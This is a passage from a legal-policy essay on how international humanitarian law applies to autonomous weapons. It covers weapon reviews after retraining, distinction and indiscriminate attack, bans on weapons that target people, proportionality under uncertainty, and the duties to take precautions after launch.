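Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and the ICRC holds that a modified weapon needs a new review if the change alters its function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, that includes any change in how it selects or attacks targets, even a change the software makes by learning. Buchan applies a similar test of "material" change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review, but defensive software that gained the ability to attack enemy networks would need one. States were still debating the threshold in September 2026, when the United Kingdom suggested replacing "substantial" with "material" in the UN text because reviewers know the latter term better.

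The test is harder to apply to retraining. At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The obvious answer is to retrain the software on pictures of tanks with tyres, but soldiers might need the new version within hours. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, write in Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that under army rules, soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidate its legal opinion, and a central office must review the weapon again. They doubt that one office could keep up with the pace of innovation seen in Ukraine.

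They suggest letting legal advisers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, delegating some approvals to regional commands, and using AI to sort urgent cases from routine ones. They also want the army to define when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a review. These changes would save time, but the advisers doing the first review would work for commanders who needed the weapon urgently.

Retraining can also make a network worse at recognising other things, as Shaya's experiment with 40 vehicle types showed. A munition retrained to recognise tanks with tyres might start to mistake farm trailers for tanks. To establish whether a change is material, the engineers therefore have to repeat the earlier tests, including those on civilian objects, and compare the results. A reviewer cannot judge this from the number of new pictures or from what the engineers meant to improve. The engineers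 can repeat the tests quickly if they have kept a large library of test images, but not if they need another 300 dives.

### Weapons that learn in use

A weapon that learns during operations may change without anyone deciding to change it. Learning to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle will not change which kinds of vehicle it attacks, but if it learns from experience which vehicles to attack, its targets may gradually depart from the profile that the reviewer approved.

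One solution is to forbid learning in use, as in the last condition on the munition. The loitering munition has little chance to learn in use because it destroys itself when it attacks, but its maker can use its video to retrain the next batch. Another solution is to examine the learning algorithm in advance and show that nothing it could learn would make the weapon's use unlawful. This may be possible for a weapon with very tight limits, but most weapons could encounter far too many combinations of events to check.

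Many lawyers therefore favour further reviews after the weapon enters service, but it will keep fighting between reviews. Suppose a fleet of reusable drones makes 20 attacks a day and the state reviews it every 30 days. A flaw that arises at a random time will go an average of 15 days, or 300 attacks, before the next review. Automatic monitoring could shorten the delay if it measures something that the flaw affects. Periodic review is much safer when learning changes a weapon's routes or aiming than when it changes which targets the weapon attacks.

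### Review throughout a weapon's life

Copeland, who has worked on legal reviews with Liivoja and others linked to the University of Queensland, proposes dividing the process into three stages. Lawyers would first explain the state's legal obligations to the designers, then determine whether the finished weapon was lawful, and monitor it in service. Australia has revised its guide to legal reviews along these lines, and Copeland reported in 2024 that the armed forces would try out the functional review over the next one to two years.

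Australia has also held expert meetings on the subject. The first, in Sydney in 2023, produced a list of 30 possible good practices. Articles of War's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), by Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, reports that participants still saw difficulties in deciding which modifications require a new review and where a review ends and day-to-day legal advice to commanders begins. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the report of the third meeting, in Geneva, records government experts explaining their national practices. In September 2026, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which helped run the Geneva meeting, asked states to ensure that their reviews of modified weapons check for "continued" compliance with international law.

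Buchan disagrees that Article 36 requires continuous review, and thinks an existing weapon counts as new only after a material change. The difference may be small for a weapon whose targeting software changes every month, since both approaches would require monthly reviews. It is greater when the conditions of the war change but the weapon does not. If the enemy starts using civilian lorries to carry its radars, for example, the evidence behind a munition's approval is out of date even though its software has not changed. Monitoring in service could reveal this, while a rule that requires review only after a modification would not. Buchan does accept that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change, for instance after it joins a new treaty.

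### Whether review is enough

Lauren Sanders and Damian Copeland argue in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that a proper review stops inherently unlawful autonomous weapons and restricts those that cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably in some circumstances. Under existing law, a reviewer should already reject a weapon so unpredictable that no commander could lawfully use it. Sanders and Copeland acknowledge that few states have much experience reviewing autonomous weapons and that there are no standard methods.

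Critics accept the duty to review weapons but doubt that it provides enough protection. Each state conducts its own reviews, and as SIPRI noted in 2015, no international body oversees them. States have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails would be very useful to an enemy. But it means outsiders cannot tell how often reviewers have refused or restricted an autonomous weapon, so neither critics nor supporters have much evidence of how well reviews work. France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and agree on best practices. This would reveal less than publishing the reviews, but would not show whether a particular review was done well.

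In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also told the UN talks that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic autonomous weapons will behave, and that testers could not reliably assess more complex ones this way. Defenders of reviews can reply that a weapon nobody can test should fail its review. That is sound in principle, but it depends on the reviewer being willing to reject a weapon that the armed forces want and have already paid to develop.

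Governments can also reach different results in good faith because they disagree about the law. The Martens Clause, a provision in Protocol I and older treaties, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule does. Some lawyers treat these principles as binding in themselves, and a reviewer who agreed might reject any weapon that selects human targets. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this reading and that the clause only helps to interpret other rules. The ICRC believes a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it recommends, but it wants a treaty partly because states disagree about which limits existing law contains.

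Liivoja, in another post in the Articles of War series, argues that states don't have to choose between reviews and new law. In the early UN talks, the governments that most favored reviews were also those most opposed to binding rules, which made supporters of a ban suspicious of reviews. But if states banned unpredictable weapons, or required a certain level of human control, they would need legal reviews to check each new weapon against those rules. This is a good argument against dismissing reviews, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient without new rules. As things stand, two states could buy the same loitering munition and read the same test report, and one could confine it to empty farmland while the other approved it for use over towns.

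## Distinction and the ban on indiscriminate attacks

A commander who sends the loitering munition over a town must comply with the rule of distinction, even if a reviewer has approved the weapon for use there. Article 48 of Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

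Under Article 52, an object must meet two conditions to be a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, a hotel full of troops by its use, and a bridge that the enemy is about to cross by its purpose.

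The rule does not protect civilians from all harm. A pilot who bombs a barracks knowing the blast will injure passers-by is not attacking them, though the rule of proportionality may still forbid the attack.

### Three forms of indiscriminate attack

Article 51(4) bans attacks that, by their nature, strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. It lists three forms:

- (a) an attack that nobody directs at a specific military objective, such as shelling a town at random;
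- (b) an attack with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
- (c) an attack with a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

Michael Schmitt (2013), then at the US Naval War College, wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* in answer to the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Schmitt uses Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War to distinguish the misuse of a weapon from a defect in it. The Scud was inaccurate, but Iraq could lawfully fire it at troops in the open desert or at very large bases. Firing it at cities was unlawful, even though they contained military objectives, because the missile could not reliably hit any of those objectives.

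The usual example of (c) is a disease that infects enemy soldiers and then spreads to other people. Hua notes that the International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons, whose destructive force nobody can contain "in either space or time".

Under this third form, an unforeseeable effect can make an attack unlawful, because commanders can hardly limit an effect they have not thought of. The ICRC holds that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what might trigger it besides enemy military vehicles is carrying out an indiscriminate attack. It compares this to "blind firing". On this view, the commander breaks the law when activating the weapon, even if it happens to hit an enemy tank. The draft UN text on autonomous weapons contains a similar rule.

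However, the Protocol requires commanders to limit effects, not to predict them in detail. If the only vehicles in a stretch of desert are enemy tanks, the commander does not need to know which tank the munition will hit. Unpredictability makes an attack unlawful only if the attack could have unlawful outcomes that the commander has not adequately guarded against. Schmitt also reads (c) more narrowly than the ICRC, as covering weapons that strike their targets accurately but have uncontrollable effects afterwards. On that reading, a munition that dives at the wrong lorry raises a problem under (a) or (b).

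### From sensor data to legal status

The munition's software turns each camera image into a score for how closely an object matches the target profile, and the munition dives if the score passes a threshold. Other weapons measure other physical properties of the object at that moment, such as heat, sound, speed or radio emissions. Such properties are nearly enough to identify a military submarine as a military objective, because a merchant ship is unlikely to resemble one on sonar and the submarine will still be a military objective an hour later.

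Shape and engine heat are not enough to identify a civilian lorry as a military objective. A lorry carrying ammunition to the front is a military objective because of its use. It normally stops being one when the driver has unloaded it and is taking a family home, although its shape and engine heat have barely changed. The ICRC warns that a target profile meant for the utility trucks of enemy soldiers could easily match the trucks of fleeing civilians. Designers can leave lorries out of the profile, but then the weapon won't attack the ones carrying ammunition.

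People are even harder to classify. A farmer with a rifle may be guarding sheep, and in some wars many civilians carry guns every day. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who is helping the enemy loses immunity from attack during the theft, but one who wants to sell the weapons does not, and a camera might record the same movements in both cases.

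*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that soldiers, like software, cannot identify fighters without uniforms and must often hold fire until somebody commits a hostile act. Software could follow the same policy by waiting until a person points a weapon at friendly troops or civilians. It would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone, but that is a military disadvantage and does not endanger civilians. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, a speaker recalled that US Marines in the 2004 battle of Fallujah had a split second to tell civilians from fighters, and said a machine could wait longer for signs of hostility. The speaker also warned that people might never be able to foresee a machine's behaviour in a battle like that. The policy also depends on the camera showing whom an armed person is aiming at, since a farmer, for example, could be aiming at a looter.

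### Surrender, wounds and doubt

Combatants can also gain protection. Article 41 forbids attacks on people whom the attacker should recognise as out of the fight. These include people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people too wounded or sick to fight back, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

The law has no single agreed sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may also look to a sensor much like one preparing to fire it. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) includes the argument that reading such body language takes cultural understanding, which biometric markers would not capture.

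*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law requires a clear expression of surrender, so attackers do not have to guess what anyone is thinking. Some systems can already recognise dropped weapons and raised hands. This answer works well for a soldier in plain view, but less well for one in smoke or half hidden by a wall, because recognition can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. Enemies who learned which gesture stops the weapon could also fake it, which would tempt the weapon's users to make the software ignore that gesture.

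The same article's discussion of the wounded relies on the "Rendulic rule", which courts derive from a trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge commanders and soldiers on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. An infantryman in a trench can hear a wounded enemy screaming, but a pilot strafing that trench cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. The article applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, whose sensors and distance from the fighting would affect what the law requires of their users.

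But commanders choose their weapons, so a commander who could have used a drone with a better camera has a weaker excuse than the pilot. The ICRC is most worried about scale, because a swarm that attacked every human shape would repeatedly strike people who were already helpless. Depending on the circumstances, using such a swarm could violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

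Article 50 requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools. Schmitt argues that doubt should prevent an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, considering the danger to friendly troops, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. Designers can easily program a munition to dive only when its score exceeds 95%, but that threshold does not change with these considerations. Schmitt concedes that a standard based on human reasonableness is hard to translate into software.

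### The same detector on a road and at sea

Even an excellent detector can pick many wrong targets when civilian objects far outnumber military ones, as with the Patriot false alarms described earlier. Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the roads in an area, and 100 of them are military. A detector that is right 99% of the time about both kinds will flag 99 of the military vehicles. It will also flag 1% of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, which is another 99, so half its targets will be civilian.

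In general, if a share m of all objects is military, and the detector flags a share s of military objects and a share f of civilian ones, the share of wrong targets is

f(1 − m) / [sm + f(1 − m)]

The table shows the same detector used in a remote sea area where nearly every contact is a warship, and in that area again after 500 fishing boats arrive.

| | Roads | Remote sea | Sea with fishing fleet |
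|---|---|---|---|
| Military objects | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Civilian objects | 9,900 | 2 | 502 |
| Military objects flagged | 99 | 97.02 | 97.02 |
| Civilian objects flagged | 99 | 0.02 | 5.02 |
| Share of targets that are wrong | 50% | 0.02% | 4.9% |

A commander who launched munitions over the roads should expect half the strikes to hit civilian vehicles, and could hardly claim to be directing them at military objectives. To reduce the share of wrong targets on the roads to 1%, engineers would have to cut the detector's error rate for civilian vehicles from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. At sea, the commander could probably use the existing detector lawfully, at least until the fishing fleet arrived and raised the share of wrong targets more than 200-fold. The commander would therefore need to know whether a fleet was likely to arrive while the weapon was active.

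No treaty specifies an acceptable share of wrong targets. Real errors would not fall evenly on civilian vehicles. An anti-tank weapon is more likely to mistake an excavator than a bicycle for a tank, so the number of building sites nearby may matter more than total traffic.

### Mistakes that the commander expects

Lawyers disagree about whether a commander may lawfully use a weapon knowing that it will probably make some mistakes. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon against troop carriers when the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that such use can be lawful, for example if destroying enemy armour is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

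The article's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article argues that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre, so the civilian deaths are incidental in both cases. Since the drone would kill fewer civilians, the law would require the commander to use it.

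The ICRC defines an attack differently. It treats each person or object that the weapon selects and engages as the target of a separate attack, which begins when the user activates the weapon. The user must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful. On this view, the cleaner with the mop is the target of an attack that the commander expected.

The article's reasoning is persuasive for a single military building, because it would be strange for the law to favour the weapon that killed more civilians. It is much weaker for a search of 100 square kilometres, where a commander might claim to be directing the weapon at "the enemy's vehicles in this district". Under Article 51(5), bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one already counts as indiscriminate.

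### Whether autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate

Some critics go further and argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful wherever anyone uses them. Their argument has five steps:

1. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects.
2. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so the weapon must be able to tell military targets from civilians.
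3. It cannot do this reliably, because legal status depends on context and intentions.
4. If it learns, it may also override the limits that people gave it.
5. Every use of it is therefore indiscriminate.

Both sides accept the ban in step 1 but disagree about how far it extends. The ICRC says users must be able to use a weapon lawfully in *all* normal or expected circumstances. Schmitt considers a weapon unlawful in itself only if it would be indiscriminate in *every* circumstance of its intended use. If a munition was discriminate in deserts but not in towns, and an army planned to use it in both, it would fail the ICRC's test but pass Schmitt's. Reviewers can remove much of this difference by approving the munition only for deserts.

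Schmitt's most important objection is that the weapon itself does not have to distinguish civilians from combatants, because people can do so by choosing where and when to use it. Even a system that, like a bomb, cannot tell them apart could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. But Schmitt adds that such a system must have limits that keep it away from civilians, and that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Schmitt therefore rejects a general ban but accepts that some autonomous weapons would be inherently indiscriminate.

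Whether machines can recognise lawful targets depends on the target. Schmitt accuses critics of demanding more of machines than of weapons under human control, since pilots routinely fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. Pilots also sometimes misidentify aircraft they can see. In 1994 the pilots of two US F-15 fighters made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. These cases show that a machine's mistakes do not automatically make it unlawful, but not that it is reliable enough to use in a city. Schmitt also wrote that no such weapons had yet "even left the drawing board", and expected sensors to solve much of the problem. The recognition tests described earlier give less reason for confidence.

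Critics such as O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, argue that a learning algorithm can supersede any restrictions in its original programming. This could be true if designers let the algorithm change those restrictions, but not if the software stays fixed after testing, and no algorithm can override physical limits such as a munition's fuel supply. The ICRC makes the narrower claim that weapons whose functioning changes after activation, and complex swarms whose behaviour people can predict only as probabilities, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. Gunners also rely on probabilities, so that alone cannot make a weapon indiscriminate. However, they have good estimates for their shells, and such estimates may not exist for a swarm in a new place.

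The argument therefore holds only for autonomous weapons that users can neither confine nor trust to recognise their targets. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that only an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons would address all its concerns, which included accountability and morality. The ICRC said in August 2026 that it aimed to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons.

Opponents of a ban would rely on existing law. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a ban won't work and that the laws of war can. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), which they wrote with Reisner, calls for legal reviews tailored to particular weapons and their battlefields. This approach fits the finding that legality depends on context, but it requires commanders not to use a weapon in towns when it is lawful only in the desert.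 Iraq fired Scuds at cities, though it could have used them lawfully in the desert.

### Banning weapons that target people

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that states ban, regardless of context, autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, whether by design or through the way they are used, and those with target profiles that represent people. Its main legal reason is that a person's status can change within seconds, while the user does not know who will trigger the weapon. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

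Autonomous weapons also face a moral objection that even perfect recognition would not remove. An ICRC expert, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites a global survey in which opponents' most common reason was that machines should not be allowed to kill.

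Supporters of a ban on using autonomous weapons against people cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which many states adopted after trying weaker restrictions, and the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before armies used them widely. The ICRC argues that a ban now would match current practice, because armies use autonomous weapons against objects. That is mostly right, although companies have built automated sentry guns to guard borders and bases.

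The main objection is that a ban would also prevent lawful and possibly less harmful attacks, such as the one on the command centre. That example uses invented casualty figures and assumes that the drone stays inside the building, but nobody can rule out such cases. The ban would also protect people unevenly, since it would shield a soldier on foot who wanted to surrender from autonomous attack, but not a tank crew who wanted to do the same. The ICRC's distinction still has a practical basis, because a target profile for tanks rarely matches anything civilian, whereas one for human beings matches everybody. Compliance would be hard to check, however, because an army could add people to a weapon's target list by changing the software.

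The most favorable setting for an anti-personnel weapon may be a closed strip of border covered by a sentry gun, where nearly everyone who enters is an enemy soldier. As with the warships, the detector would mistake few civilians for soldiers. But some of the soldiers might be crossing to surrender, and having few civilians in the area would not reduce the risk to them.

A ban on targeting people would still leave civilians in vehicles and buildings at risk. The NGO Article 36 supports such a ban in *Targeting people* (2019) but stresses that it would not be sufficient. The ICRC therefore also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, which would exclude the ammunition lorry. Earlier versions of the UN text contained this restriction, but the July 2026 draft had neither it nor a ban on targeting people.

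## Proportionality and precautions when the future is uncertain

An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful because of the harm it does to civilians nearby. Article 51(5)(b) of Protocol I forbids any attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 lists the precautions people must take before and during an attack.

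"Expected" and "anticipated" refer to the future, so proportionality depends on what the attacker could know at the time, not on the actual death toll. On February 13, 1991, US aircraft bombed a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad and killed more than 400 civilians who were sheltering there. The United States said it had believed the building was a military command centre and had not known civilians were inside. If that belief was reasonable, the deaths did not make the attack disproportionate. Critics replied that the building had been an air-raid shelter during Iraq's war with Iran, so the planners should have checked for civilians. Conversely, a commander who expects a strike to kill 50 civilians for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if all 50 are away that day.

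### The reasonable commander

The usual test for proportionality comes from the trial, at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An unforeseen effect is therefore not a violation by itself, but attackers are not excused for failing to foresee excessive casualties that a sensible person with the same information could have expected.

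In the loitering munition example, suppose soldiers have just inspected the area by drone and seen nobody, but a family is hiding in a drainage pipe. The commander could not reasonably have expected the family's deaths. The commander has a much weaker case if a surveillance drone was ready and nobody flew it, because Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets.

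A harder case arises when a commander knows that a munition's error rate is unknown for the planned conditions. Suppose engineers tested it over farmland in summer, and the commander wants to use it over snow-covered villages in January. The commander cannot assume that the error rate is zero, and has to get better information, restrict the attack until even a bad result would be acceptable, or not launch the munition. If none of the restrictions would be enough, launching it could also be indiscriminate under Article 51(4), because the commander cannot limit its effects.

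Commanders do not need certainty, which no weapon could give them. Several states declared when they joined Protocol I that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them, and no treaty specifies how much doubt is too much. But a court should be less forgiving of an army's ignorance about its own weapon than of its ignorance about the enemy, which is often unavoidable. Ignorance about its own weapon is largely the army's choice, since it could have tested the weapon in snow before the war.

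### What software can and cannot calculate

In a proportionality judgement, someone has to estimate the civilian harm, and someone has to decide whether the military advantage justifies it. People often treat these as a single step.

Armed forces already use software to estimate civilian harm from the blast radius of a warhead, the type of building and the number of people likely to be inside. These programs handle fixed buildings better than moving people. According to a 2009 US military briefing, the American method left out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence planners could not reasonably predict. Those people may make up most of the civilians at risk from an autonomous weapon that searches for hours.

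The estimate also has to cover every place where the weapon might strike. Suppose a commander judges that the munition will hit a genuine air-defence vehicle, but is unsure where:

| Place of the strike | Probability | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 90% | 0 |
| Beside a house | 8% | 3 |
| Beside a full school | 2% | 30 |

The average is 0.08 × 3 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.84 deaths. The most likely number is zero, and the worst is 30. Article 51 does not specify which of these figures is the "expected" harm. An army that used the average might find 0.84 deaths acceptable for one vehicle and launch. Under the ICRC's rule that every possible strike must be lawful, the commander would have to justify the strike beside the school on its own or rule it out. The ICRC's approach is better here, because the average does not reveal a danger that the commander could remove by excluding the school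 and its surroundings from the search area. The approach is harder to apply to remote possibilities, since almost any weapon could kill 30 people in some imaginable accident. The ICRC limits the duty to changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable, which leaves some room for judgement.

Weighing harm against advantage is a different task, because deaths and destroyed radars have no common unit. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably not assign the same relative values to harm and advantage. The advantage also depends on the rest of the war. For example, a radar that threatens tonight's air raid may hardly matter tomorrow.

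In a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, Schmitt suggested a way around part of this problem. Commanders could decide in advance how much civilian harm they would accept for a type of target, such as a tank, and the software would hold fire if the expected harm exceeded that limit. Schmitt doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage robustly by themselves. With a preset limit, the commander still weighs military advantage against civilian harm, and the software only compares the expected harm with the limit. This works as long as the commander's reasons for the limit still hold. Suppose a vehicle is a target because it threatens an air raid, and the raid is called off an hour after the munition is launched. If the limit was two civilian deaths, the munition will still strike when two deaths are expected, even though the vehicle no longer threatens anybody.

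### How long a judgement stays valid

The user of an autonomous weapon has to make a judgement at launch that will still be right when the weapon strikes. Suppose the 100-square-kilometre area is thinly populated, and groups of civilians enter it at random at an average of two an hour. If the commander has just confirmed that it is empty, the chance that no group has entered after t hours is e^(−2t), which is about 61% after 15 minutes and 2% after two hours.

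A smaller area also helps because people enter across its edge. A 2 km by 2 km square has a fifth of the perimeter of a 10 km by 10 km square, so if traffic is spread evenly, 0.4 groups will enter it each hour.

| Time since the area was known to be empty | No arrivals, 10 km × 10 km | No arrivals, 2 km × 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 61% | 90% |
| 35 minutes | 31% | 79% |
| 2 hours | 2% | 45% |

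The middle row uses the conditions set by the cautious reviewer described earlier, who allowed an inspection up to 20 minutes old followed by a search of up to 15 minutes. The age of the inspection matters as much as the length of the search, so a strict limit on search time achieves little if the last photograph of the area is hours old.

These figures are not the chance of killing anyone, because a group at a random spot in 100 square kilometres has less than one chance in 10,000 of being within 50 metres of a particular vehicle. But families use the same roads as air-defence crews and shelter beside the same buildings, and a family is in danger anywhere if the software mistakes its lorry for a target. Nearby fighting can also make many people flee at once. If arrivals rise to 20 groups an hour, the chance that the large area is still empty after 15 minutes is below 1%.

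Limits on area and time therefore determine whether what the commander believed at launch is likely to still be true at the moment of the strike. In a 2016 background paper for the UN talks, the NGO Article 36 argued that a larger area and a longer operation necessarily reduce human control when the surroundings are equally complex. It also observed that the commander's intentions may change during the operation. If the radar matters only because aircraft will pass at six o'clock, ending the search at six prevents a later strike that could kill civilians without any military advantage.

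A loitering munition can strike only once, but a reusable drone may strike ten times in a few minutes, and each strike can change the situation for the next. Neighbours may run to a burning vehicle to help the wounded, or the first two strikes may open a route for aircraft, leaving the third with little military value. Limiting the drone to two strikes would require a person to reassess the situation before it could strike again, which limits on time and area alone might not.

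### What counts as one attack

The rules on proportionality and precautions apply to each "attack", so how much one human judgement can cover depends on what counts as a single attack. Article 49 of Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or ...", but sets no boundary between one attack and the next. That gap seldom mattered much when a person had to aim and fire each weapon.

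A broad reading of "attack" covers everything a weapon does between launch and return. Suppose a commander sends out a group of reusable drones for six hours, and they hit 12 air-defence vehicles in different places. On this reading, the commander needs to make only one proportionality judgement, at the start, so the twelfth strike relies on information up to six hours old. On the ICRC's narrow reading, the strike on each target is a separate attack. One person may still launch all the drones, but only after judging whether each possible strike would be proportionate.

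The choice of reading also affects the proportionality assessment. If 11 of the strikes kill nobody and the other kills six civilians, the broad reading means weighing six deaths against the destruction of 12 vehicles, while the narrow reading means weighing them against the destruction of one. Under the broad reading, a strike that would be excessive on its own could therefore count as proportionate.

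The broad reading has a respectable legal basis. When they joined the Protocol, states including the United Kingdom and Germany declared that the advantage anticipated from an attack means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. This makes sense for air defences. Destroying one of 12 radars may achieve nothing while the other 11 cover the same sky, so judging each strike separately would undervalue all of them.

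However, the declarations only address how to count the advantage, and don't establish that a judgement still holds hours after it was made. A commander who counts a vehicle's contribution to the whole operation still has to ask whether hitting it in a particular street would kill too many people.

The NGO Article 36 takes a position between the two readings. It accepts that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, but argues that an attack must have boundaries in space, time and purpose if the law is to work. It fears that armies will gradually come to treat whole operations as single attacks, and that lawful operations will then include many strikes that would have been unlawful if judged separately. It concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to another without a new human judgement. This is a plausible account of what the rules are for, but it doesn't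 settle how large an attack can be, so a state could accept the principle and still call six hours of strikes one attack.

States could avoid defining "attack" by limiting the number of engagements directly. At the UN talks on September 1, 2026, Norway asked to restore the text's reference to the number of engagements, which the chair had removed. According to the UN transcript, Norway called a cap on how many engagements can occur before some kind of reauthorisation "a very practical way" to keep results in line with the judgement made before activation. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the reference back, while Denmark welcomed its deletion. Norway accepted that the remaining phrase, "scale of operation", covers the number of engagements, so the dispute was over how explicit the text should be.

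### Precautions after release

Article 57 addresses most of its detailed precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A soldier with a rifle can check the target, decide to attack and stop the attack, but with an autonomous weapon these steps can be hours and many kilometres apart. The people responsible may be unable to carry out some of them after the weapon is released.

Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A commander using an autonomous munition cannot verify the specific vehicle it will hit, but can verify the target profile, the test results and the contents of the area. The software makes the final comparison between an actual vehicle and the profile. The NGO Article 36 regards leaving the legal decision to such software as giving up a human responsibility. But the software can also add a check that older weapons, such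 as artillery shells, lack. Article 36's objection is strongest where the commander's own checks were so general that the software's comparison is effectively the only one.

Planners must also choose means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The commander makes this choice, mostly before launch. If a remotely piloted drone could destroy the same vehicle with less danger to civilians, and using it is feasible, the commander must use it. The same rule would require the autonomous weapon if it were less harmful.

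When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to select the one that endangers civilians least. A munition that dives at the first match it finds may not do this. If one air-defence vehicle is in a field and another is beside a clinic, a pilot who could see both would have to attack the one in the field, but the munition will hit the one beside the clinic if it finds that one first. Commanders can reduce this problem by sending the munition only where any vehicle it finds would be an acceptable target. Engineers could also program it to survey the area before choosing, though its sensors would still have to recognise the clinic.

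Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Only people can give this warning, and they have to give it before launch. A warning that covered 100 square kilometres would also reach the radar crews, who could switch off their radars and hide. Travellers who entered the area an hour later might never hear it. Civilians who stay after hearing a warning are still civilians, so the commander must include them in the estimate.

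The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the hardest to reconcile with a weapon operating without human contact. It applies if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive harm, but the treaty does not say to whom this must become apparent. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, nobody will know that a school bus is beside the target. The rule is better read as requiring the commander to consider before launch whether cancelling will be possible, and to accept tighter limits on area and time if it will not. If no duty arose in such cases, an army could escape the rule by launching weapons that send back no information.

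Finland pointed out at the UN talks that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's own software can abort an attack later than a person could, according to the United Nations transcript. This is an advantage over a shell. For instance, designers could make the munition break off its attack if its camera detected more than two people within 50 metres of the target. But the software will abort only for reasons it has been programmed or trained to recognise, and it cannot detect from its camera that the air raid has been called off. A shell also passes its point of no return only about a minute before impact, whereas a munition without a communications link may pass it two hours before.

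### Constant care

Article 57 begins with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. This duty is wider than the rules on attacks because it also covers activities such as moving troops through a town, and it continues after someone activates a weapon.

Norway relied on the duty of constant care on September 1, 2026, when it objected to draft wording that seemed to treat a judgement made before activation as sufficient. Norway said such a judgement may be enough in some cases, but constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan was concerned that a commander who had been diligent before launch would satisfy the text "whatever the system was capable of doing" afterwards.

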